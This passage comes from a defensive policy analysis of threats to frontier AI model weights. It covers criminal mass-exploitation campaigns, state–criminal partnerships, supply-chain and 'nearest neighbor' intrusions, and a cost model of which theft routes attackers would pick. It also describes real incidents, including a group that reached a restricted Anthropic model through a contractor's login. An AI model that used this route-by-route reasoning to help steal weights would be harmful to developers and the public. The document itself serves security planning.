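States can also make more than one attempt. Three independent state operations, each with a 60 percent chance of success, have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which is higher than the chance for the 100 criminal operations. A leading state can run many standard operations a year, so criminals are more likely to succeed only when the state commits very few of those operations to the target.

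The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. That is unlikely when the attempts use the same exploit, because an exploit that fails once against a developer's defences will probably fail every time. The table shows how much this matters, with the first attempt having a 2 percent chance of success in every row.

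| What happens across 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each attempt is independent | 87% |
| One developer in five has a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance, and the others are safe | 20% |
| One developer in twenty has a weakness that gives each attempt a 40% chance, and the others are safe | 5% |
| The chance falls by a tenth after each failure because the developer improves its defences | 18% |

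In the second and third rows, extra attempts soon stop raising the figure, because a developer without the weakness is safe however often criminals try. Real attempts probably fall between these rows and full independence, since different gangs use different exploits and staff make new mistakes every week. Attackers can also learn from one another's failures or buy access that someone else has gained, which would push the figure back up.

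A developer's risk also depends on whether all 100 operations target it. A single mass campaign usually amounts to one attempt per company. If it reaches 100 companies and each has a 2 percent chance of losing something valuable, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, but each company's own risk is still 2 percent. A government worried about theft from any developer should look at the combined figure. But far fewer than 100 companies develop frontier models, so the government would need to count several campaigns against each of them to reach 87 percent.

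### Whether reach leads to stolen weights

There is a serious case that mass campaigns threaten weights. The size of the weights protects them no better against these campaigns than against a patient insider. ThaiCERT's *Harvard University Hit by Cl0p Ransomware Attack on Oracle E-Business Suite* (2025) reports that Cl0p published more than 1.3 terabytes of Harvard's data. At one gigabit per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours, and the Oracle attackers had eight weeks before the fix. They would not need to know that a company had weights, because these groups copy data first and sort through it later.

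Weights would also be well suited to extortion. Nobody can reverse the publication of a model, so a developer would be under great pressure to pay, even with little assurance that the criminals would keep their promises. In June 2023 Cl0p announced that it had deleted the data it took from governments, but Emsisoft notes that in July the group listed Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, as a victim.

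However, the servers breached in these campaigns hold invoices, personnel records and design drawings because their software is made to store such things. A developer has little reason to keep weights there. Harvard said that the Oracle attack affected one small administrative unit. Stealing isolated weights would take a second stage, in which attackers study the network, find the right servers and get past defences that other companies don't have. An exploit that defeats one of SL3's two layers of security would still leave the attackers facing the other, however many times they used it.

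Mass exploitation also makes financial sense for criminals. Ukhanov and colleagues explain that attackers who choose applications full of sensitive data don't need to spend time and resources on lateral movement. A gang that can steal from dozens of companies without going beyond the first server it breaches at each one would earn less by spending months on one hard target.

That preference doesn't prove that these gangs lack the skill, though. CISA describes the group behind Cl0p using tools to spread through victims' networks in other attacks, as Storm-2603 did in 2025. If such a gang decided that a frontier model was worth months of work, its operation would look like the targeted OC3 attack that SL3 is meant to stop. The developer's estimate of who wants its weights would then matter again, and the gang's record of hitting thousands of companies would be weak evidence of its chances.

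The case is harder when two attackers divide the work. CISA reports that the same group has sold other criminals access to hacked corporate networks. A mass campaign might leave a web shell on a minor server at an AI developer, and the gang could sell that access to a more patient buyer who specifically wants the weights. The buyer would then have a foothold inside the company that it might never have gained alone.

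Mass campaigns are probably a small direct threat to weights kept on isolated servers, and a much larger one to forgotten or badly separated copies. Separation has to cover passwords and keys as well as machines. MOVEit's attackers could collect cloud storage keys through the same web shell they used to steal files. A developer that had connected MOVEit to a storage account also holding model files could have lost those files without the attackers moving to a second machine.

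## Cooperation between states and criminals

A gang that sells access to a hacked network may know nothing about the buyer. If the buyer works for a state, the break-in becomes the first stage of an intelligence operation, and neither the gang's nor the state's usual place on RAND's scale describes the combined attack. States and criminals also cooperate more closely, and some forms of cooperation undermine the ranking much more than others.

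### Six forms of cooperation

| Form | What happens | Who chooses the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hired contractor | A state pays a private firm to break in | The state, or the firm if it hopes to sell the results |
| Tolerated group | Officials leave criminals alone or shield them from arrest | The criminals |
| Group given tasks | Officials tell a criminal group what to attack | The state |
| Private gain | People who hack for a state also hack to enrich themselves | The hackers |
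| Sale of access | One side breaks in and sells the way in to the other | The seller first, then the buyer |
| Borrowed tools | A state uses criminals' malware or servers, with or without their consent | The state, from among the criminals' victims |

The best-documented contractor is i-Soon, a Chinese company that at times had more than 100 employees. *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, a US Department of Justice indictment unsealed in March 2025, alleges that i-Soon hacked for China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security from about 2016 to 2023. The company allegedly worked with at least 43 of their local bureaus and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus a fee for analysing the contents. Sometimes a bureau named the target, and sometimes i-Soon picked one itself and then looked for a bureau to buy the data.

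i-Soon was part of a larger market. On the same day, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) also announced charges against members of another group, APT27. The FBI (2025) concluded that China's use of such firms encourages indiscriminate hacking and gives the government plausible deniability.

Contractors fit RAND's scale fairly well, because the state's money and legal cover count as part of the operation. But the label "state" can overstate an attacker's capability. A local bureau that pays $50,000 for an inbox is buying something a crime syndicate could also afford, and i-Soon's work was uneven. In 2017 its staff sent links to a fake login page to more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, without success. In 2018 a former employee tried about 63 accounts at the US Department of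 Commerce and its trade agency, and failed partly because the trade agency used multifactor authentication, which RAND lists at SL1.

Russia has both tolerated and given tasks to Evil Corp, a Moscow crime group built around one family. The group extorted at least $300 million from victims around the world. According to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), Russian intelligence services tasked the group before 2019 with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior official of the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the father-in-law of the group's leader, connected the group to the intelligence services. After the US indicted and sanctioned members in December 2019, he used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

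The evidence that the state protected Evil Corp is more specific than the evidence of what the gang did in return. CrowdStrike points out that the 2024 reports gave no details of the operations that Evil Corp carried out for the state. HSToday's *Russia's FSB Protected Evil Corp Gang That Carried Out Nato Cyber-Attacks* reports that the British agency called the relationship unusually close, so it is probably a poor guide to how most Russian gangs operate. Protection gives a gang no new skills, but it lets members keep working after their names are public. Some Evil Corp members went on to write new ransomware, and others switched to other groups' ransomware.

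The clearest example of a state-linked group hacking for private gain is an Iranian group that security firms call Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten. The main account is the FBI, CISA and DC3's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), a joint advisory by US law enforcement, cyber defence and military agencies. The group steals sensitive data from organisations in countries such as Israel and Azerbaijan, which the FBI believes it does for Iran's government. Under the name Br0k3r, it has also sold administrator passwords for networks around the world. More recently, it worked directly with affiliates of several ransomware gangs. It gave them access, helped them lock the victims' networks and advised on the extortion in return for a percentage of the ransom.

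Members of the group worried about Iran's government tracking their cryptocurrency, so the FBI thinks the government probably did not approve the ransomware work. APT41, a Chinese group that the security firm FireEye described in 2019, similarly mixed espionage with theft from video game companies.

State hackers who also work for private gain may attack organizations that don't interest their state. The Iranian group compromised American schools, town governments and hospitals, which had no obvious reason to prepare for a state-linked attacker. A developer whose model is of little interest to any government could also wrongly assume that it need not prepare for one. The group's methods were familiar, though. It searched the internet for network equipment with particular flaws, much as the mass-exploitation gangs do, and sometimes installed new web shells immediately after the owner had fixed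 the flaw.

Access brokers specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access. They are usually criminals, but Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a case in which the seller may have been a state. In May 2024 Jumpy Pisces, a group within North Korean military intelligence, entered a company's network through a compromised user account and spread its tools to other machines. In early September an unidentified attacker used the same account to enter the network, remove the security software and deploy Play, a ransomware whose operators say they don't rent it out. The North Korean tools contacted their control server until the day before the ransomware attack, and the server went offline the next day. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the two groups cooperated, but could not tell whether Jumpy Pisces had sold the access or joined Play as an affiliate.

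The last form needs no agreement. Amadey is criminal malware that lets its operators control infected computers remotely, usually to install cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft reported that in March and April 2024 an FSB group it calls Secret Blizzard used Amadey infections to reach devices associated with the Ukrainian military. Secret Blizzard ran a small survey program on infected machines and installed its own spying software on those that looked interesting, such as ones connecting through the Starlink satellite service. Microsoft could not establish whether the group had paid to use Amadey or secretly taken over its control panels.

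### How common these partnerships are

Public evidence on how often states and criminals cooperate consists mostly of individual cases and officials' impressions. Hiring contractors appears to be routine in China, since many bureaus dealt with a single firm. Microsoft called Secret Blizzard's use of other attackers' footholds unusual but not unique, and said the group had used criminal campaigns in Ukraine at least twice since 2022. The FBI said that a "significant percentage" of the Iranian group's operations against US organisations were aimed at ransomware, but did not give a figure.

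North Korea accounts for most of the recent cases. Bitdefender's *The Korean Leaks* describes how Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean state group, became an affiliate of the Qilin ransomware gang in early 2025. Later that year, Qilin claimed 33 victims in a South Korean campaign, nearly all of them financial firms, after a breach at an IT provider they shared. Bitdefender considered Moonstone Sleet's involvement in the campaign "plausible and probable", but based this mainly on the choice of victims and the timing. *Lazarus APT group deployed Medusa Ransomware against Middle East target* (Paganini, 2026) reports Symantec's finding that Lazarus, another North Korean group, used the Medusa gang's ransomware.

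Governments describe a broader trend of cooperation between states and criminals, but in less detail. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports on a sanctions list that includes both a firm tied to Russian military intelligence and two hosting companies accused of renting servers to ransomware gangs. Being on the same list doesn't show that they worked together.

These sources could overstate cooperation, because security firms like to publish surprising cases, or understate it, because a state that quietly buys a password from a broker may go unnoticed. A reasonable reading is that contracting is normal, while joint operations between spies and gangs are a minority practice that has become easier to find since 2024.

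### How a pair can outrank both partners

Suppose a criminal group has a login at one of a developer's suppliers, and a regional bureau of a state's intelligence service wants the developer's model.

| | Criminal group | Regional bureau | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 hackers | 8 operators and analysts | 16 |
| Money for the operation | $600,000 | $700,000 | $1.3 million |
| Access | Login at the supplier | None | Login at the supplier |
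| Legal cover | None | Yes | Yes, if the bureau extends it |
| Computers to run a stolen model | None | Yes | Yes |
| Category by people and money | OC3 | OC3 | OC4 |

The criminal group has the login and the state bureau is stronger in almost every other respect, so neither dominates the other. Together they exceed both OC3 limits, ten people and $1 million, so an analyst who ranked them separately would place the partnership one category too low.

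The category understates what has changed. Suppose that stealing the weights takes three independent steps, and that each partner has these chances of completing them:

| Step | Criminal group | Regional bureau | Better partner at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the developer's network | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Find the weights and reach their servers | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy them out without detection | 25% | 75% | 75% |
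| All three | 2% | 9% | 36% |

If the two attacked separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 11 percent. Working together raises that chance to 36 percent, because the group is strong where the bureau is weak. Two attackers with the same strengths would gain much less from an alliance. If the group worked with a second gang that had the same odds at every step, its chance of success would still be 2 percent.

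The theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014 had a similar division of labour. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two hired hackers, one of whom, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cyber criminals. Prosecutors alleged that the officers, instead of arresting Belan, gave him information that would have helped him avoid police abroad, and that he also used his access to search for credit card and gift card numbers. The officers got the accounts they wanted, and in return Belan got protection that he could not have gained through hacking skill.

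A partnership raises the category most easily when the state partner has modest capabilities. If a leading service is already mounting an OC4 operation, a gang's help doesn't raise the category, because OC4 by definition includes everything in OC3, though it may still save the service months of work. So cooperation should most worry a developer that has ruled out determined attacks by top states and assumes that smaller services can't do much.

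### Ranking an operation that has not happened yet

RAND's scheme can accommodate such partnerships because it ranks operations. A joint operation is ranked by the partners' combined means. The hypothetical partnership is an OC4 operation, which SL4 is meant to stop, and the definitions still hold.

That answer is correct, but it helps mainly after the fact. A developer chooses a security level years before a gang and a state bureau find each other, and the partnership may not exist until the gang has something to sell. In one of the alleged i-Soon cases, employees broke into the mail server of a large American religious organisation, gained access to about 200 addresses and then offered the inboxes to the ministries. At least one ministry took an interest and gave i-Soon further directions. RAND asks developers to estimate how much effort an enemy would commit to stealing their weights,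 but in this case the ministry committed some of its effort only after the break-in. An intelligence service that would never have spent $5 million on a target might spend $50,000 if someone is already selling a foothold there.

Defenders may not be able to tell during an attack whether a state or a criminal group is responsible. An analyst who saw only the first three months of the Jumpy Pisces intrusion would have expected espionage, while one who saw only the last days would have taken it for ordinary ransomware. A technician who found Amadey on a Ukrainian laptop might reasonably have taken it for minor cryptomining malware and deleted it. Attackers can also disguise their purpose deliberately. In late 2020 the Iranian group ran a campaign called Pay2Key that published victims' data as an extortion gang would, but the FBI believes it aimed to undermine Israeli cyber infrastructure rather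 than collect ransoms.

Even large amounts of technical evidence can leave the relationship open. The South Korean security firm AhnLab compared Lazarus with Gunra, a ransomware group that appeared in April 2025, for AhnLab's *Operation Double Barrel*, a report that accompanied a joint advisory by four South Korean agencies. The Record's *North Korea's Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers* (2026) lists the overlaps:

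- Both exploited the same flaws in security software that South Koreans need for banking and government services.
- Both used the same control servers, file names and tools for gaining wider permissions.
- Both used the same cryptographic key fingerprint, which works much like a signature.

Researchers had previously linked Gunra, tentatively, to Eastern Europe because its ransomware came from the leaked code of an older gang. AhnLab said the overlaps could mean collaboration, shared infrastructure or access brokering, and declined to attribute both campaigns to one actor. CISA and its partners described Gunra in August 2026 as a service that affiliates use, so a single affiliate with North Korean tools might leave many of the same traces as an agreement with the whole gang. North Korean units are also hard to tell apart because they often share staff, infrastructure and malware, according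 to MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups.

Whichever explanation is right, a developer should respond the same way. A stolen login or a criminal infection at an AI company could be the first step in someone else's operation, so the security team should identify the most capable buyer who might want the weights and plan for that buyer to start from inside the network.

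A developer can also weaken the partnership without knowing who the partners are. In the invented case, removing the supplier's login cuts the chance of entering the network from 80 to 20 percent and the chance of a complete theft from 36 to 9 percent. These are the bureau's chances without the gang, which contributed only the entry. Controls that close easy ways in therefore also protect against states that depend on criminals to find them.

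### What limits cooperation

The Iranian group didn't tell its ransomware partners that it was in Iran and was deliberately vague about its nationality. Its members also feared their own government's attention, so the group was apparently hiding from both its partners and the government. Open association with a state can cost a gang money. After the 2019 sanctions, Evil Corp found it harder to get victims to pay, and some members abandoned their online accounts and went underground. Gangs therefore have some financial reason to avoid partners who attract sanctions.

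Suppose the handover in the invented example could fail because the group is lying, the login has expired or the developer notices. Even if a failure ends the operation, the partnership still does better than the bureau working alone as long as the handover succeeds more than one time in four. Distrust would have to be severe to make cooperation pointless, at least when the partners' strengths differ this much.

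Two sets of intruders also give a defender more to notice. Microsoft thought that using another attacker's access is less useful against well-defended networks, where good monitoring can detect both attackers. The Play case only partly supports this. Security software blocked one of Jumpy Pisces's programs, but another kept running, with quiet periods, for more than three months. A developer at SL3 or above should do better than the average victim, but only if someone acts on the alerts.

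States and criminals working in the same network may have conflicting goals, because spies want to stay hidden and ransomware reveals the break-in. Partners may also disagree over politics. Qilin's operators wrote that they were preparing a report on one victim's bridge and tunnel drawings for "Comrade Kim Jong-un". They dropped the reference in later posts, and Bitdefender thinks other affiliates probably objected.

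Stolen weights would sharpen the conflict between states and gangs. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals needs the copy to stay secret, while a gang could earn more by threatening to publish the model or by selling it several times. The state would have to trust the gang to delete its copy, or keep the gang away from the weights. It can avoid this problem by buying only a login from the gang, which need never learn what the state took. Distrust is therefore more likely to prevent long joint operations than to prevent a single sale of access, which also gives the developer the least warning.

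## The cheapest route and weakly defended partners

A state that buys a login from a gang has picked the cheaper of two ways into a network. Attackers make such choices throughout an operation, because weights usually exist in more than one place and several companies may have access to them. Cheapest-route targeting means choosing the route with the best return, given its cost, chance of success and risk of exposure. Against such an attacker, the weights are only as safe as the easiest route to them.

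It follows, as RAND warns, that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Uber, for example, kept database backups in a less secure environment outside its main systems, and attackers took user data from there.

### Routes, steps and skill

An attacker needs only one route to succeed, so the least defended route matters most. Within a route, the attacker has to complete every step, so one hard step can stop the attempt. If a route's three steps succeed 90, 90 and 5 percent of the time, the whole route works about 4 percent of the time. But if another route works 40 percent of the time, the attacker will use that instead. A break-in at a supplier is therefore dangerous when it opens a new route or removes the hard step from an existing one, and much less dangerous when it only makes an easy step easier.

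An intelligence service with excellent hackers may still use a stolen password, because the password works and the service keeps its better tools for targets that need them. An analyst therefore learns little about an attacker's category from seeing a simple method, and a developer that notices only phishing emails can't conclude that only amateurs are interested in it.

Even the cheapest route into a well-guarded target can be very expensive. Stuxnet was malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the planners attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant. Few organisations could have done this, and the planners went through outside companies because attacking the plant directly would have been harder.

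### Three routes before and after an upgrade

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a hardened store that a few employees can reach. It also lets a partner, such as a cloud company, run the model on the partner's own servers. Both companies start at SL3, and then the developer moves its systems to SL4 while the partner stays at SL3.

An attempt is worth making if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the weights to the attacker, exceeds the spending plus the expected loss from exposure. Dividing by the chance of success gives the lowest value at which the attempt pays:

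cost per theft = (spending + chance of exposure × loss from exposure) ÷ chance of success

In this hypothetical example, exposure costs a criminal group $0.5 million in arrests and lost servers, and a state $5 million in lost tools and diplomatic trouble. All the figures in the table are invented. The three numbers in each description are the spending, the chance of success and the chance of exposure.

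| Attacker | Route | Developer at SL3 | Cost per theft | Developer at SL4 | Cost per theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Weight store | $1M, 4%, 40% | $30M | $1M, 1%, 40% | $120M |
| Criminal group | Employee | $0.6M, 10%, 40% | **$8M** | $0.8M, 4%, 40% | $25M |
| Criminal group | Partner | $0.8M, 6%, 20% | $15M | Unchanged | **$15M** |
| State | Weight store | $3M, 40%, 20% | **$10M** | $6M, 10%, 40% | $80M |
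| State | Employee | $3M, 25%, 40% | $20M | $4M, 15%, 40% | $40M |
| State | Partner | $4M, 40%, 20% | $12.5M | Unchanged | **$12.5M** |

At SL3, the criminal group would bribe an employee and the state would attack the store. After the upgrade, both would steal the weights from the partner. The upgrade makes attacking the store eight times as expensive for the state, but it raises the state's cost of stealing the weights by only a quarter, from $10 million to $12.5 million.

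The upgrade does more against the criminal group, raising the cost of its cheapest theft from $8 million to $15 million. If the group could sell the weights for $10 million, the attack would be worth trying at SL3 but not after the upgrade. A state that valued the weights at $50 million would attack in either case.

Most of the remaining benefit depends on the partner. If the partner also improved its security until it was no longer the cheapest route, both attackers would find it cheapest to go through an employee, which would cost the state $40 million and the group $25 million. Spending more on the partner after that would achieve little until the developer made its staff harder to recruit.

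The developer gains least from the upgrade if the partner was already the weakest point. Suppose the partner's defences are so poor that a theft there costs the criminal group $5 million and the state $6 million. Both attackers would choose the partner before and after the move to SL4, so the upgrade would not raise the cost for either. The two costs are also nearly the same, so the developer could infer little about who could afford to attack from the distinction between criminals and states on which SL3 and SL4 rest.

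The stronger attacker does not always face the lower cost. In the SL3 column, the state has a better chance than the criminal group on every route, as nested tiers require, but the group's cheapest theft costs less because the group spends less per attempt and loses less when caught. A criminal group may therefore think a model is worth attacking when a more capable state would not.

The table understates the value of hardening when an attacker tries several routes. At SL3 the state could make all three attempts for $10 million, the OC4 budget ceiling, with a 73 percent chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent. At SL4 the same budget covers only two attempts, and the best pair, the partner and an employee, gives a 49 percent chance. The attacker also has to know that the partner holds a copy, although developers usually announce which companies host their models. The partner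 may have only an older or smaller model than the one in the store.

### Entry through a supplier or a neighbour

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in its updates, and about 18,000 customers installed it. US officials later found that the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers read government email, and Microsoft found that they had viewed some of its source code.

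RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco among the companies affected by the SolarWinds attack and notes that many AI organisations depend on them. The attack also affected the Pentagon and CISA, which both take security seriously. Customers received the backdoor through a software update, and updating promptly is the main defence against leaked exploits. The attackers needed patience and skill to get into SolarWinds' software, but reaching each additional customer then took very little extra effort.

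An attacker can also use an organisation that has no business with the target. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes a case that the security firm Volexity investigated in 2022:

1. The attackers tried common passwords on an internet-facing service of the target, which Volexity calls Organization A. Some worked, but multifactor authentication kept them out.
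2. They broke into Organization B, across the street, and found a computer that had both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter.
3. They used the adapter to join Organization A's Wi-Fi network.

They had also broken into another organisation nearby, from which they could reach the Wi-Fi of both. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* places the target in Washington and reports that the attackers exploited a known flaw. They apparently wanted data from people with expertise on Ukraine, shortly before Russia's invasion. Volexity struggled to identify them until Microsoft published details in 2024 of a group usually known as APT28, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

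Volexity calls the technique the "nearest neighbor" attack. It is close to a controlled test of whether attackers take the easiest route, since the same attackers with the same passwords met one strong defence and went round it. Multifactor authentication blocked an easy route and forced a state group to break into at least two other organisations, which probably took much more time. Organization A had no say in its neighbours' security, so no contract could have helped, but it could have required more than a password to join its Wi-Fi.

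Drift is a sales chat program that many companies connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program act inside another without anyone logging in. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The theft didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce itself, a poisoned update or access to a building across the street.

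The attacker then searched the data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that collecting such credentials was the attacker's main purpose. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Larsen said that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations and that the attacker had automated the copying.

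If an employee pastes a cloud key into a customer support record, the key is only as safe as the sales software connected to that record, such as Drift. If the key opens a storage account holding model files, Drift is part of a route to the weights, though a defender would be unlikely to list it as one. No public evidence links the Drift theft to any model's weights.

### Incidents around AI companies

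Suppliers have also exposed information about AI companies, although no public account says that any of the following incidents exposed model weights.

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, on the site where developers manage access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 attackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported a dataset that included some OpenAI customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. The dataset contained no passwords, access keys, payment details or conversations with a model, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect convincing phishing messages. The stolen data is therefore mainly useful for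 tricking someone, an early step in an attack.

The next case began with Trivy, a program that developers use to check their software for known flaws. TechInformed, citing the monitoring company Datadog, reports that a single campaign moved from Trivy on 19 March 2026 to LiteLLM on 24 March and to software from the communications company Telnyx on 27 March. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many AI models. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a notice to a security mailing list, warned that the malicious version stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

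Mercor, which supplies training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed that it was one of the victims of the LiteLLM attack (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Reports tied the attack to a group called TeamPCP, but Lapsus$ claimed to hold hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor declined to say whether Lapsus$'s claim was connected to the breach or whether anyone had taken customer data.

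Some of the information may have helped a small group gain unauthorised access a few weeks later to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group, from a private Discord channel, got in on the day Anthropic announced the programme by guessing the model's web address. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the login of a member who worked for an outside contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they based their guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor.

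If these accounts are right, a compromised vulnerability scanner led to a compromised package, then to a data supplier, and then to a clue about where Anthropic kept a restricted model. The last steps are the least certain because they rest on Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, though Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

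The Discord group is hard to place on RAND's scale. Its members apparently spent almost no money and used no exploit, which suggests OC1, but the contractor's login gave them an insider's access, which belongs in OC3. The insider worked for another company, so an insider threat program at Anthropic that watched only its own employees would not have covered this person.

### Access to a model and possession of its weights

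Someone with access to a model sends it questions and receives answers, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its host controls. The developer can therefore still close the account. The Mythos group had access, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had the weights. To get them, the group would have needed at least one more step, through defences that an ordinary login doesn't open.

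Unauthorised access still matters, especially for a model that a company has restricted because of its hacking abilities. In this case, gaining access took no great skill, and Fortune reported that the group still had it about two weeks after first using the model. Long-term access can also let a rival reproduce some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, without obtaining the weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that several Chinese companies have done this on a very large scale. But a developer that treated every such incident as a theft of weights would misjudge which defences had failed.

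The known leaks of actual weights are a stronger reason to worry about partners. RAND cites Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Llama leaked after Meta gave it to outside researchers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of the company's model. Both leaks thus apparently began with copies the developer had given to someone else, so nobody had to defeat the developer's own security. A partner with a strict contract and a much more valuable file would probably be more careful, but weights can escape through people who receive them legitimately.

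### Whether a developer can check its suppliers

RAND has an answer to the objection about weak partners, because its SL3 list requires that "supply chain security is commensurate with the organization's security". Its summary of the level calls for securing the full supply chain, including the air conditioners. Thieves once entered the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. On this reading, a developer with a poorly defended partner hasn't reached SL3, and the hypothetical developer whose partner is still at SL3 never reached SL4.

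This definition is sound, and it answers the objection that the scale ignores partners. It also makes a security level much harder to verify, because a developer has to establish facts about companies it doesn't run. "Commensurate" could mean that a supplier has the same controls as the developer, or only enough to protect what the supplier can access. The second reading is more practical. Mixpanel didn't need SL3 to hold a list of email addresses, but a company that hosts the weights probably needs all the developer's controls.

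Some suppliers are hard for a developer to vet or replace. In 2022 Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's own vendors, and RAND reports that 366 companies were exposed. Those companies could have reviewed Okta thoroughly without ever hearing of the vendor. A company can use open-source software such as LiteLLM without signing a contract with anyone, so it has nobody to question. A developer can replace a web analytics tool in days, as OpenAI did, but it can't easily switch processor makers or insist on inspecting Microsoft.

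Even a cooperative supplier may know little about a breach or be slow to share what it knows. OpenAI says that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November and handed over the affected dataset on 25 November. Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as compromised.

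RAND's higher levels rely less on trusting suppliers. SL2 requires a review of vendors' security, and SL3 adds an inventory of software. SL4 requires all software to meet the third level of the SLSA standard, which lets users check where a program came from and how its makers built it. Such a check might have caught the malicious LiteLLM package if the thieves had published it outside the project's normal build process. At SL5 a developer accepts software and hardware only if it made them itself or got them from an extremely reliable source, so it avoids most suppliers instead of inspecting them.

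Simple arithmetic supports reducing the number of suppliers with access. If 50 suppliers have access that could help a thief, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 64 percent. Halving each supplier's risk through better reviews would lower that to about 39 percent, while cutting the number of suppliers with access to 10, with no change in their individual risk, would lower it to about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and one breach seldom leads to the weights. But reducing access is also easier to verify, because a developer can count the logins it has issued but can't measure whether a supplier's risk has halved.

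This approach is hardest to apply to a partner that has to run the model, because that partner needs the weights in some form. Confidential computing may help. It uses processors that keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip, so the machine's operator can't read it. A bribed administrator at the partner would then have to defeat the hardware as well. The developer would still have to trust the chip maker, but it would have far fewer companies to check. RAND puts confidential computing at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

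## State capability held in reserve

An intelligence service that can steal weights from a developer's careless partner has no reason to show the developer what else it can do. Its reserve is the capability it holds back while easier methods work. If states hold a large reserve, the attacks that victims detect are poor evidence of where those states belong on RAND's scale.

### Why a capable state uses simple methods

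An attacker risks losing a secret tool each time they use it. A victim who records the attack can pass the evidence to the software's maker, whose fix then protects other targets. The victim can also copy the tool, as Buckeye appears to have done with an Equation Group backdoor. An attacker who guesses a password reveals much less and can later guess another.

Exposure also harms a state politically. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, point out that Stuxnet broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer. They think its planners may have given this harm too little weight because they did not expect the code to escape. A state can more easily deny password guessing, since criminals do it too.

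An easy route to the weights is often open. In the invented table of three routes, the state took whichever was cheapest per theft, even if it had better tools.

### When to use a tool and when to wait

Axelrod and Iliev turn the trade-off into a formula. Their attacker holds a "resource", a way into one target that may consist of zero-days, an insider or both. Each year the attacker sees the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the resource now. It knows how often high stakes occur but not when they will next come. The model has four quantities:

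- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The discount rate (w) is the value today of a gain worth 1 next year, which they set at 0.9.
- The threshold (T) is the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.

Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. An attacker who uses the resource gets G and keeps a chance S of having it next year. One who waits gets nothing now and keeps the better chance P. The value of the resource, V, is therefore

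V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

which rearranges to

V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

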